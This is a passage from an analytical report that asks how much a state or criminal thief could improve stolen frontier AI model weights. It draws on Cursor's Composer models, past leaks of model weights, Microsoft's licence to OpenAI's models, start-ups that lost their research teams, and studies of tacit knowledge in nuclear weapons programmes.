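| Claude Opus 4.7 | | 64.8 | (80.5) | (69.4) |
| GPT-5.5 | | 64.3 | (77.8) | (82.7) |

On Cursor's own test, Composer 2 scored 25 points above its base model, Moonshot's K2.5, and 3 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which got 58.2%. Some of the gain came from fitting the model to Cursor's harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bugs to fix in several programming languages, K2.5 got 65.1% in Cursor's harness, but Moonshot reported 73.0%. Composer 2 got 73.7%, only 0.7 points above Moonshot's figure. On Terminal-Bench, where the model works at a command line, Composer 2 beat Moonshot's figure for K2.5 by 11 points, and Composer 2.5 beat it by more than 18.

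*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported that Composer 2.5 came third on an outside index of coding agents compiled by Artificial Analysis. It scored 63, against 67 for Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, each running in its maker's own harness at high effort. It came first on one of the index's component tests, and it beat both rivals when they ran in Cursor's harness. It was also much cheaper, at $0.44 a task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at full effort.

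About two months after K2.5 appeared, a company that had not trained it made it far better at programming. Two months later, the company had nearly matched the best models in that field. This is evidence that outsiders can build on a model's weights.

### Who paid for the improvement

Cursor did most of the computing itself. Lee Robinson, one of its vice presidents, said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2 came from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85%. If the computing that went into K2.5 counts as one unit, the totals are:

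Composer 2: 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 units, of which Cursor supplied 3

Composer 2.5: 1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7 units, of which Cursor supplied about 5.7

Nobody outside the company has checked these shares, and Cursor had a motive to overstate its own part. Its announcement of Composer 2 had not mentioned Kimi, and Robinson was answering users who had found out. The figures probably also leave out failed experiments on both sides. But if they are roughly right, the published weights saved Cursor a quarter of the computing for its first model and about a seventh for the second. A thief who wanted to improve a stolen model by as much would need several times the computing that the theft had saved.

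The saving in know-how may have mattered more than the saving in compute. Moonshot had settled the architecture, gathered and filtered the data, and successfully trained a model with a trillion weights, and Cursor had not yet done any of that at this scale. Cursor announced alongside Composer 2.5 that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times the total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported in June that the new model would be about the size of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and would not be built on an open-source one. If "ten times" means ten times the compute of Composer 2.5, the new model would use about 67 units, and starting from K2.5 would have saved 1.5% of that compute.

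The model appears to have come out in July as Grok 4.5. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026), Cursor called it its most powerful model yet, and the first it had built for more than software engineering. CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that SpaceXAI trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, was by then buying Cursor's maker for $60 billion. Cursor used another developer's weights until it had the chips to train its own.

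### What Cursor had and a thief might not

Cursor had permission to build Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot said that Cursor was using the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor could therefore sell the result under its own name, hire openly for the work and ask for help. A company selling a model made from stolen weights would have to hide where it came from, which could be hard, since Cursor's customers recognised Kimi in Composer 2 within days.

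Fireworks also did part of the engineering. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time answering practice tasks. Fireworks ran this work on clusters in the United States and Europe while Cursor trained the weights elsewhere. After every training step, Cursor had to send the new weights to all those clusters. It sent only the changes, which came to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, tiny numerical differences can send a token to one set of experts when the model answers and to another when the training program replays the answer, so that the program corrects the wrong part of the model. To prevent this, Cursor recorded the choice of experts while the model answered and imposed it during training, a technique other researchers had already published.

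Moonshot had described K2.5 in its own report, so Cursor knew the model's architecture and something about its training. A thief of closed weights would have to work out the architecture, as the forum contributors in the previous section imagined, and would know much less about how the developer had trained the model.

Cursor has published its training recipe but not its data, and its users would be the hardest part to replace. The company says it releases checkpoints, or intermediate versions of the model, to the public and uses people's reactions as the reward for further training, which produces an improved checkpoint several times a day. It also draws on the product for its tests, whose tasks resemble what programmers really ask for. In CursorBench, the median request is 390 characters long and calls for 181 changed lines of code, while the typical task in two well-known public tests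 calls for 7 to 10.

How much of this a state thief would lack depends on who does the work. An intelligence service with no AI laboratory would lack nearly all of it. But a state that steals a frontier model would probably hand it to a domestic developer that already trains large models, runs its own servers and has millions of users. Such a company needs no licence if the state protects it, and does not need Fireworks if it has its own inference team. It can also read Cursor's report, and the team of 54 people credited there is not impossibly large. It would be short of chips and, if the stolen model had an unusual design, of knowledge about how that design behaves in training. Cursor's success is therefore better evidence of what a rival developer could do with stolen weights than of what a criminal gang could do.

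### Three models that did leak

Outsiders have also worked from weights that the owner never meant them to have. The three best-known cases involved models that are small by present standards, and the users were mostly hobbyists and academics.

In October 2022, NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories and anime-style pictures, had its image model stolen within days of launching it. NovelAI had made the model by further training Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, on anime drawings. An intruder got into its code repositories and took the image models, including their full weights, and source code. NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, sent GitHub a takedown notice against a user who was distributing its "model and development code", apparently for the second time. The leak supports Banerjee's remark that someone who can steal weights can often steal the code too.

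The code made the model easy to use. Within days, the developer of the most popular free program for Stable Diffusion added support for components from the leak. Hobbyists fine-tuned the model and merged it with others by averaging the weights, which works when two models share an architecture and a common ancestor. Many of the popular anime models of the following year, such as Anything V3, descended from NovelAI's model. Nobody ran a standard test, so whether any of them was better than the original is a matter of taste. NovelAI lost exclusive use of one model, but it remained the developer of its service and in November 2023 released a successor based on a newer and larger version of Stable Diffusion.

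In February 2023 Meta published a paper describing LLaMA, a language model in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights, and the code for running it. It offered the weights to researchers who applied. A week later someone posted a download link for the weights on the message board 4chan. Since the paper and code were already public, the weights were the only part outsiders had still lacked to run the model.

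Outsiders built on the models quickly. Within about a week, Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released a program that ran the smallest one on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned that model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for under $600, and a team from several American universities made a chatbot called Vicuna from the next size up for about $300. Both relied on text from OpenAI's models, a form of distillation. These groups could have got the weights by applying to Meta, so some of this would have happened without a leak. Another group used the paper's description of LLaMA's training data to assemble a similar collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, which shows how useful a published recipe is even without the weights.

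Meta had trained LLaMA only to continue text, so the outsiders' versions were much better at holding a conversation, but the outsiders did not overtake Meta as developers. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, with 40% more pre-training data and chat versions trained on more than a million human judgements, and most hobbyists switched to it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released less than two weeks after the leak, was much more capable than any of these models.

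The third leak involves two rounds of building on another developer's weights. In January 2024 an unknown user posted a model called Miqu, with 70 billion weights, to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that early testers found it equal to or better than Mixtral, the best open model from the French developer Mistral, and that only GPT-4 beat it on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms ‘leak’ of new open source AI model* quotes him as saying that the company retrained it from Llama 2 as soon as it had its whole cluster of chips. He said pre-training finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, which was ten weeks after Llama 2 came out.

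The leaked file, Miqu, was a quantised copy, with the weights rounded to fewer bits, and Mistral had watermarked it so that it could be traced. Hobbyists converted the weights back to a format they could train, though this could not restore the precision lost in rounding. They published fine-tuned and merged versions, which some users preferred to the original. A month after the leak, Mistral released Mistral Large, a stronger, closed model, and by April Meta was giving away Llama 3, a newer model the same size as Miqu.

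Mistral got further with another developer's weights than the people who downloaded Miqu did. It had a cluster, a trained staff and a compact recipe, and it used Llama 2 so that it had something to show customers while it built its own models. Cursor did much the same with Kimi two and a half years later. The leaks are weak evidence about what a government could do with stolen weights, because the outsiders had little computing power and no full-time teams. But they are fair evidence that weights alone do not turn a loose group of enthusiasts into a rival developer.

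### Two teams, one base

It is hard to tell from these cases how much of a developer's advantage lies in post-training. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, came close to testing this in November 2025. It took the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, trained by the Chinese developer Z.ai, and post-trained it on worked examples and then with large-scale reinforcement learning. Z.ai had also released its own finished version, so two teams had started from identical weights.

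In Prime Intellect's own tests, its model, INTELLECT-3, beat Z.ai's version by roughly six points on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, roughly eight on a set of programming problems, and only about one on graduate-level science questions. Prime Intellect, a much smaller company than Z.ai, had the better post-training, at least on tasks with answers that a program can check. Z.ai had published its model a few months earlier, and methods were improving quickly, so some of the difference may come from Prime Intellect's use of newer methods. Prime Intellect also published its training code and many of its practice tasks, which a thief could use too.

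Post-training know-how therefore seems less exclusive than the argument assumes. Prime Intellect had an advantage over most thieves, though, in starting from the base.

### Why improvement may stall

A developer serves the finished model to its customers, so the finished weights sit on the most machines and are the most likely to leak. The base model may exist only in the developer's archive. A thief who wants the finished model to behave differently has to work against its earlier training. Heavy reinforcement learning may also narrow the model. Several research groups have argued that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to pick solutions it could already find, and reduces the variety of its attempts. If a model always tries the same approach, its attempts all earn the same reward, so the advantage, A, is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing.

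Cursor tracked both the average score on its tests and the best score out of several attempts. The best score would stay flat if the model were only learning to choose among solutions already within its reach, but both scores rose throughout the training. K2.5 seems to be available only in its finished form, so unless the partnership gave Cursor an earlier checkpoint, the company restarted pre-training on a finished model and got a large improvement from it. If so, having only the finished version is an inconvenience for a thief with enough computing power, and perhaps a more serious problem for one who can do only light fine-tuning.

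Jacob Springer and colleagues reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) that more pre-training does not always produce a better final model. They compared two copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model, that its developers had saved during pre-training, one after 2.3 trillion tokens and the other after 3 trillion. The longer-trained copy predicted text better, but after both had the same instruction training, it scored over 2% worse on several standard tests. Their explanation is that the weights become more sensitive as pre-training goes on, so any change to them, including random noise, does more damage than it would have earlier.

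If this held at the frontier, a stolen model would be hard to improve because its makers had trained it so thoroughly. The effect in the study was small, and OLMo-1B has a thousandth as many weights as K2.5. Cursor's experience suggests the opposite, since more pre-training on code led to better results from reinforcement learning, though Cursor was adding a specialty and Springer's group was adding general assistant behavior. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model. If the effect did occur there, the model's owner would face the same difficulty as the thief but could go back to an earlier copy.

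Developers who build on someone else's weights are also limited to that model's size and architecture. Cursor's team thought that K2.5 was probably smaller than the closed models it was competing with. Cursor's earlier results suggest that further training on an unchanged base brings diminishing returns. It used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for Composer 1, on the same pre-trained model, and the score on CursorBench 3 rose only from 38.0% to 44.2%. It then changed the base, added continued pre-training and ran reinforcement learning again, and the score rose to 61.3%. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can say how much of the gain came from the better starting point, but the team's own tests on Qwen suggest that the starting point matters. This helps a thief with the first model, since a stolen frontier model is the best starting point there is, but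 the thief would need a new base for the model after that.

### Has anyone passed the frontier this way?

No developer is publicly known to have overtaken the best general models by further training another developer's weights. Cursor's Composer 2.5 came closest, in programming, but it still scored 13 points below GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, and Cursor made no claims for it in other fields.

These developers' progress is limited evidence of how far a thief could improve a stolen frontier model, because they all started from models that were already behind. K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench 3 when the best model scored 63.9%, and Cursor closed nearly all of that gap. A thief who stole a frontier model would start with the gap already closed. It is doubtful that the same effort would then improve the model by as much again, since the makers of frontier models have already done much of what Cursor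 did to K2.5. Cursor's extra training was also large only in proportion to K2.5, which took fairly little computing to train. If the stolen model had taken ten times as much computing as K2.5, Cursor's 5.7 units would add little more than half to what its makers had used.

Even a modest gain would give the thief a better model than the one it stole, and perhaps a better model than the victim's until the victim finished its next one. Testing this would require giving the weights of a leading closed model to an outside organisation with its own chips and engineers. The closest case so far is Microsoft, which has a licence to OpenAI's models.

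## What happens to an organisation that has the weights but not the team?

Microsoft has had lawful access to the weights of OpenAI's models for years. It runs them in its own data centres, sells access to them through its Azure cloud service and builds them into Copilot, its AI assistant. It has more money and chips than almost any thief could get, but the people who trained the models work for OpenAI. Three much smaller companies, Inflection, Character.AI and Stability AI, lost their leading researchers in 2024 but kept their models.

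### What Microsoft's licence covers

When Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract in October 2025, they set different terms for OpenAI's research intellectual property (IP) and for its models and products, according to Microsoft (2025). Research IP means "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", and includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use. It excludes the architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code of other models. Microsoft has rights to research IP until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI as capable as people at most work), whichever comes first. Its rights to models and products last until 2032. An amendment in April 2026 kept the 2032 date but made the licence non-exclusive, according to Microsoft (2026).

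On paper, Microsoft was far better off than someone who had copied a weight file. It could see the architecture and use OpenAI's code for running and adapting the models, and it had a right to OpenAI's confidential methods.

Microsoft's right to OpenAI's methods did not guarantee that OpenAI would explain them. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The New York Times reported the next month that OpenAI employees were complaining about Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who had shouted at one of them on a video call because he thought OpenAI was delivering its technology too slowly. In March 2025 The Information reported in more detail that Suleyman had pressed OpenAI's staff to explain how o1 worked and objected that they had not handed over documentation of how they made it reason. Both accounts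 rest on unnamed people, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold the information. But if the accounts are right, Microsoft could run o1 and still had to ask how OpenAI had made it.

The missing explanation soon became public. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a reasoning model, R1, along with a description of its training. Microsoft released its first reasoning model in June 2026, almost 21 months after o1 and more than 16 months after R1. A lack of explicit knowledge could explain the first few months of that delay, but hardly the rest.

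When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that customers had no need to worry even if OpenAI disappeared, because Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work. Yet he evidently preferred to have OpenAI's staff too, because in the same few days he offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Altman got his post back within the week, so nobody found out what Microsoft could have done with GPT-4's weights but without OpenAI's staff.

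### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft has adapted OpenAI's weights for particular jobs. For example, GitHub, its site for programmers, offers coding models that it fine-tuned from some of OpenAI's smaller models. But Microsoft trained its own general models from scratch.

The first of these models, MAI-1-preview, came out in August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, whereas xAI had used more than 100,000 for its Grok model, according to Albergotti's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (2025). Suleyman said that some of the techniques came from the open-source community. On LMArena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, the model ranked 13th for text, behind models from OpenAI and five other developers, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft debuts in-house AI models as it builds independence from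 OpenAI* (2025).

MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's reasoning model of June 2026, has about a trillion weights and uses 35 billion of them for each token. According to the storage engineer Lockwood's notes on the model, Microsoft trained its base on 30 trillion tokens using 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips. Microsoft claimed that the finished model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a difficult software engineering test. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) rated it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, which was then six months old.

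Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, the base for its next generation of models, on 15 October 2026. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion weights, 80 billion of them active at a time, and was trained on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days. Suleyman told employees the same day that it was a stronger base than the one beneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*, which relays a Business Insider report, says the comparison drew on technical information Microsoft held about OpenAI's models.

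Outsiders got a better look at that claim in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common yardstick for base models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should publish their models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen. For a passage of *N* tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability the model had given to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the second, and so on. A perfect predictor would score 0. Suleyman replied the same day with Microsoft's scores on OpenAI's own test text, which OpenAI had allowed him to publish. He said that both companies' models cut text into tokens in the same way, so that the figures were directly comparable. The scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*. The last column converts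 each into the typical probability that the model gave to the right token, e^(−L), on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural ones.

| Base model | Developer | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-1 Base | Microsoft | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-2 Base | Microsoft | 0.819 | 44% |
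| Model behind OpenAI's recent mathematical results | OpenAI | about 0.76 | 47% |

Suleyman called Microsoft's 0.819 "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol, a more modest claim than the one he had made to his staff. OpenAI's newest models were already below 0.8. On this single measure, which Microsoft reported itself, the company had therefore come within about one generation of OpenAI in pre-training.

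The same scores suggest that Microsoft was still weak in the training that follows the base model. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concluded that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. MAI-1 Base, which seems to be the model beneath MAI-Thinking-1, predicted text better than GPT-4 had. On those figures, Microsoft's base model in mid-2026 was probably at least as good as the one beneath GPT-5.2, yet its finished model was weaker. This inference is shaky because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which may distort the older scores, and Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch in OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement.

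If post-training was Microsoft's weak point, a thief of finished weights would already have what Microsoft found hard to produce, and would face the same difficulty only when building the next model. Cursor's and Prime Intellect's results suggest that a company can learn post-training, though neither did it at the frontier.

By its own account, Microsoft had narrowed the gap in programming by mid-November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 has 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.

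### Why Microsoft took so long

Microsoft held the best weights in the world but took years to make a comparable model, partly because it was hardly trying for most of that time and its contract limited what it could try.

Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own before 2030, The Decoder reported. The original agreement also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, according to Inc. Russia. Suleyman said in June 2026 that his division had been formally free to pursue "superintelligence" for only about six months. The new contract still limits the compute Microsoft can use for any model it builds with OpenAI's IP in pursuit of AGI, though the limits are well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of 2025.

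Microsoft also had little reason to compete with OpenAI, its supplier. It received each better model that OpenAI finished, and it owned about 27% of OpenAI. Nadella used to argue that AI models would become commodities, and The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* called his change of mind in March 2026 striking. By August, Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, was calling self-sufficiency a long-term mission in an interview with Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*.

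Once the contract and the motive changed, progress was quick. MAI-Base-2 appeared less than a year after the new agreement. Its final training run took

16,000 chips × 38 days × 24 hours ≈ 14.6 million chip-hours

which would cost $44 million to $58 million at $3 to $4 an hour. Any large state could pay that. The chips would be harder for some states to get. The 16,000 that DeepSeek expected to get were Huawei's, each of which does only a fraction of the work of Nvidia's.

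Before that quick year, Microsoft spent a slower period assembling a team. It hired Suleyman and most of his previous company's staff in March 2024, two and a half years before MAI-Base-2, and kept recruiting. It also held rights to OpenAI's research throughout. Suleyman stresses that his division trained its June models from scratch, on licensed data and without distilling other developers' models, but a team can do that and still know which of a partner's methods worked. Nobody outside the two companies can say how much the MAI models benefited from what Microsoft's engineers had learned from OpenAI.

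Microsoft's decision to start from scratch is less discouraging for a thief than it looks. Microsoft had customers who cared where a model came from, a licence that would expire, and limits on what it could build with OpenAI's property. A state thief would have none of these reasons to leave stolen weights alone. It could also compare its own model with the stolen one, as Microsoft did using private information about OpenAI's models. With the stolen model on its own machines, it could run both on the same private tests whenever it liked and see how far behind its own was, and in which subjects.

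Microsoft's experience is fair evidence that holding a frontier developer's weights does not make a rich company a frontier developer. Microsoft first had to recruit specialists, buy clusters and build several weak models. Its experience is little evidence of how fast a state in a hurry could do the same, because Microsoft was not in a hurry until late 2025.

### Inflection

The team that Microsoft hired in 2024 came from Inflection, a start-up that Mustafa Suleyman had founded two years earlier with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and made a chatbot called Pi. On 7 March 2024 it released a new model, Inflection-2.5. Inflection said the model was trained with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4 and reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average score on a set of tests. Twelve days later, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the roughly 70 employees moved to Microsoft.

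According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, of which some $620 million was for a non-exclusive licence to its models and $30 million was for its promise not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft did not buy Inflection, which kept its weights, code and name and used much of the money to repay its investors.

Under a new chief executive, Sean White, Inflection turned to business customers. In October 2024 it released Inflection 3.0, with one version tuned for conversation and another for following instructions, and sold it as part of a package for companies that wanted AI on their own premises. White told TechCrunch in November that Inflection, which had claimed near-parity with GPT-4 about eight months earlier, would no longer compete to build the next generation of frontier models.

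Inflection kept its weights and gave up its ambitions when the team left, but it no longer had its investors' money either, so the case is weaker evidence for the value of the team than it looks. The company had planned a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips, and training the next model would have taken hundreds of millions of dollars that it no longer had. White's decision was sensible for a company of that size, and would have been even if Suleyman had stayed without the funds.

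The team was capable but did not produce a frontier model at Microsoft either. It had a rich employer, a licence to its own old model and rights to OpenAI's models, but it worked under a cap on compute, and Microsoft already had a better supplier. Its first large language model there, MAI-1-preview, took 17 months and ranked 13th. A state thief could make the opposite mistake to taking the weights without the team, by recruiting good people and then failing to give them enough chips or a clear reason to build.

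### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built. They founded Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, and trained its language models themselves. In August 2024 both returned to Google with about 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees, most of whom worked on training models and on voice.

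Google paid about $2.7 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal, officially for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language-model technology. Much of the money went to buying out the investors. The Journal's sources regarded Shazeer's return as the main reason for the price. If so, Google valued one researcher and his colleagues at more than most companies spend on training a model, though a price set in a bidding contest is weak evidence of what know-how is worth.

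Character.AI still had its weights, about a hundred employees and millions of users. It immediately announced that it would rely more on other developers' models and focus its own work on post-training and the product, since many more pre-trained models were now available. Ten days earlier, Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. A year after the announcement, Character.AI's new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told Wired that the company had given up its founders' aim of building AGI and was working from open-weight models. It also continued to make new things, and in April 2025 it presented AvatarFX, which turns a still picture into a talking video.

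Shazeer became one of the technical leads of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro topped the LMArena ranking in March 2025, eight months after his return. Google also had thousands of other researchers and its own chips, so nobody can isolate his contribution.

Character.AI's case is therefore weak evidence of whether a company that has lost its model-builders could pre-train another model, because it had a cheaper choice. It does show how quickly weights can lose their value to their owner. The company had a working pipeline for its own models, but within a year or so it found someone else's more useful to start from. A thief who stole weights of that quality would have faced the same choice, but one who stole the best model in the world would not, at least until open-weight models caught up.

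### Stability AI and Black Forest Labs

Stability AI, a London company, paid for much of the computing behind Stable Diffusion, which hobbyists and NovelAI later adapted. Its designers included Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, who worked on the method at a university in Munich before joining Stability. The three left in early 2024. Stability kept all its models but received no payment for the researchers. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive the same month the press reported their departure.

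Before the departures became public, the group had written a paper on the next version, Stable Diffusion 3, describing its architecture, its training method and a series of models with up to 8 billion weights. Stability published the paper in March. In June it released the weights of a 2-billion-weight version, and users soon posted many of the model's pictures of people lying on grass with tangled limbs. Stability admitted in July that the model had not met the company's standards. In October it released Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose largest version was better received and had about 8 billion weights, as many as the biggest model in the March paper. Stability's later image releases were mostly faster or adapted forms of that model.

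Rombach and his colleagues meanwhile founded Black Forest Labs, which launched publicly on 1 August 2024 with $31 million from investors and a new image model, FLUX.1. The model had 12 billion weights and a design descended from the one in the Stable Diffusion 3 paper. In the company's own tests, people preferred its best versions to Stability's strongest model and to leading closed models from Midjourney and OpenAI. Within two weeks, Elon Musk's xAI was using FLUX.1 to generate images in its Grok chatbot. Black Forest Labs released a much larger successor, FLUX.2, in November 2025 and soon afterwards raised another $300 million.

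Of the three start-ups, Stability gives the best evidence for tacit knowledge. Stability and Black Forest Labs both had the published recipe, and Stability also had the unpublished weights and training code, but Black Forest Labs made a better model sooner. Money explains less of the outcome here than it does at Inflection. Stability was in serious trouble in the spring of 2024 and reportedly owed suppliers about $100 million, but in June new investors put in about $80 million, more than twice what Black Forest Labs had announced, and the suppliers forgave most of the debt.

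Some of the difference comes from other causes. Stability had no permanent chief executive for three months, had other products to pay for, and chose to release the small version of its model first. FLUX.1 was also 50% larger than Stability's largest model. Image models were cheap to train compared with frontier language models, so a small group with a good recipe could train a new one from scratch in a few months. A state thief with a stolen language model would need much longer to train a successor, and could not count on the victim publishing a comparable paper explaining how.

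### Team, money or chips?

In all these cases something else changed along with the team, or was missing already.

| Organisation | Weights it held | Experienced team | Money and chips | Reason to build a better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft before October 2025 | OpenAI's best | Partial, from March 2024 | Ample, with a contractual cap on training | Weak |
| Microsoft afterwards | OpenAI's best | Large and growing | Ample | Strong |
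| Inflection after March 2024 | Its own, near GPT-4 by its own account | Mostly gone | Too little for a frontier run | Weak |
| Character.AI after August 2024 | Its own | Lost its leading model-builders | Enough to serve its users | Weak, with free base models available |
| Stability AI after March 2024 | Its own | Lost its leading image researchers | Short, then refinanced | Strong |

The ideal test would be an organisation with frontier weights, plenty of chips, a strong motive and no experienced team. None of the five rows fits, partly because an organisation with money and a motive soon hires a team, as Microsoft did. One that cannot afford to hire usually cannot afford to train either. Companies that lost their researchers had also run short of money and lost ambition, so how they fared afterwards tends to exaggerate the importance of the team.

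The people involved disagree about what matters most, and some give inconsistent answers. Suleyman said in his June 2026 keynote, published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), that "Intelligence is now a function of compute." Inc. Russia reported that he also said at the event that the quality and composition of training data were becoming more important than the scale of compute, and that about half of the data for his models was high-quality code. If he is right about compute, a thief with enough chips could do without much of the victim's know-how. If he is right about data, the thief needs files that the victim may keep on the same network as the weights. He did not put his researchers' tacit knowledge first in either remark, although he had changed employers with a whole team of researchers.

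Microsoft's last year is the closest comparison to a well-funded state that has already gathered its people. It suggests that such a state could get close to the frontier in pre-training within about a year, given tens of thousands of good chips and staff who have trained large models before. A state without those staff would first have to find or train them, which took Microsoft longer than the year of building. There are no examples among companies of an owner that had the design, the money and an urgent motive but still had to form its team almost from nothing, but there are among governments that set out to build nuclear weapons.

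## What did nuclear programmes show about copying a design without its designers?

Several governments have tried to build an atomic bomb from another country's design. Unlike the companies in the last section, some of them had a working design, a huge budget and an urgent motive, but they lacked the people who had made the design. The best-known study of how they fared is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* by the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995). They asked whether the world could forget how to make the bomb, so they had to work out how much of the know-how was in documents and how much was tacit, held only by people.

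### Could the bomb be "uninvented"?

The study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory, interviews with weapons designers, and the record of later bomb programmes.

Los Alamos needed far more people than its founders expected. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists had understood the principle of the bomb from the start but had badly underestimated the engineering. Published physics was not enough to build a bomb, but the rest need not have been tacit knowledge. Much of it may have been ordinary engineering that nobody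 had yet done or written down.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty people, most of them current or retired staff of the two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. By the time of the interviews, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said they still relied on judgement to decide which predictions to trust. They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured force of a test explosion came within 25% of it. A new designer with a background in the right kind of physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty. Another had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

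Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to say that judgement comes only from testing, since that makes a ban look more dangerous. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban also thought judgement mattered, as did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons designed close to the limits of what would function. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a simple first weapon may need less judgement. The interviews are therefore better evidence about what it takes to stay at the front of a field than about copying one finished design.

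MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for about two generations, the people with the tacit knowledge would die, and their successors would have to reinvent the bomb, even with the old documents in front of them. Their reservations were that later engineers would know a bomb was possible, could draw on skills from nuclear power and other industries, and might find a cruder and quicker way to build one. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) still called the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong". Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons programme, along with its materials and institutions.

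### The Soviet copy

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, worked on the design of the bomb at Los Alamos as a member of the British team. In June 1945 he met a courier in Santa Fe and gave him a description and detailed diagram of the type of bomb the Americans would test in July and drop on Nagasaki in August.

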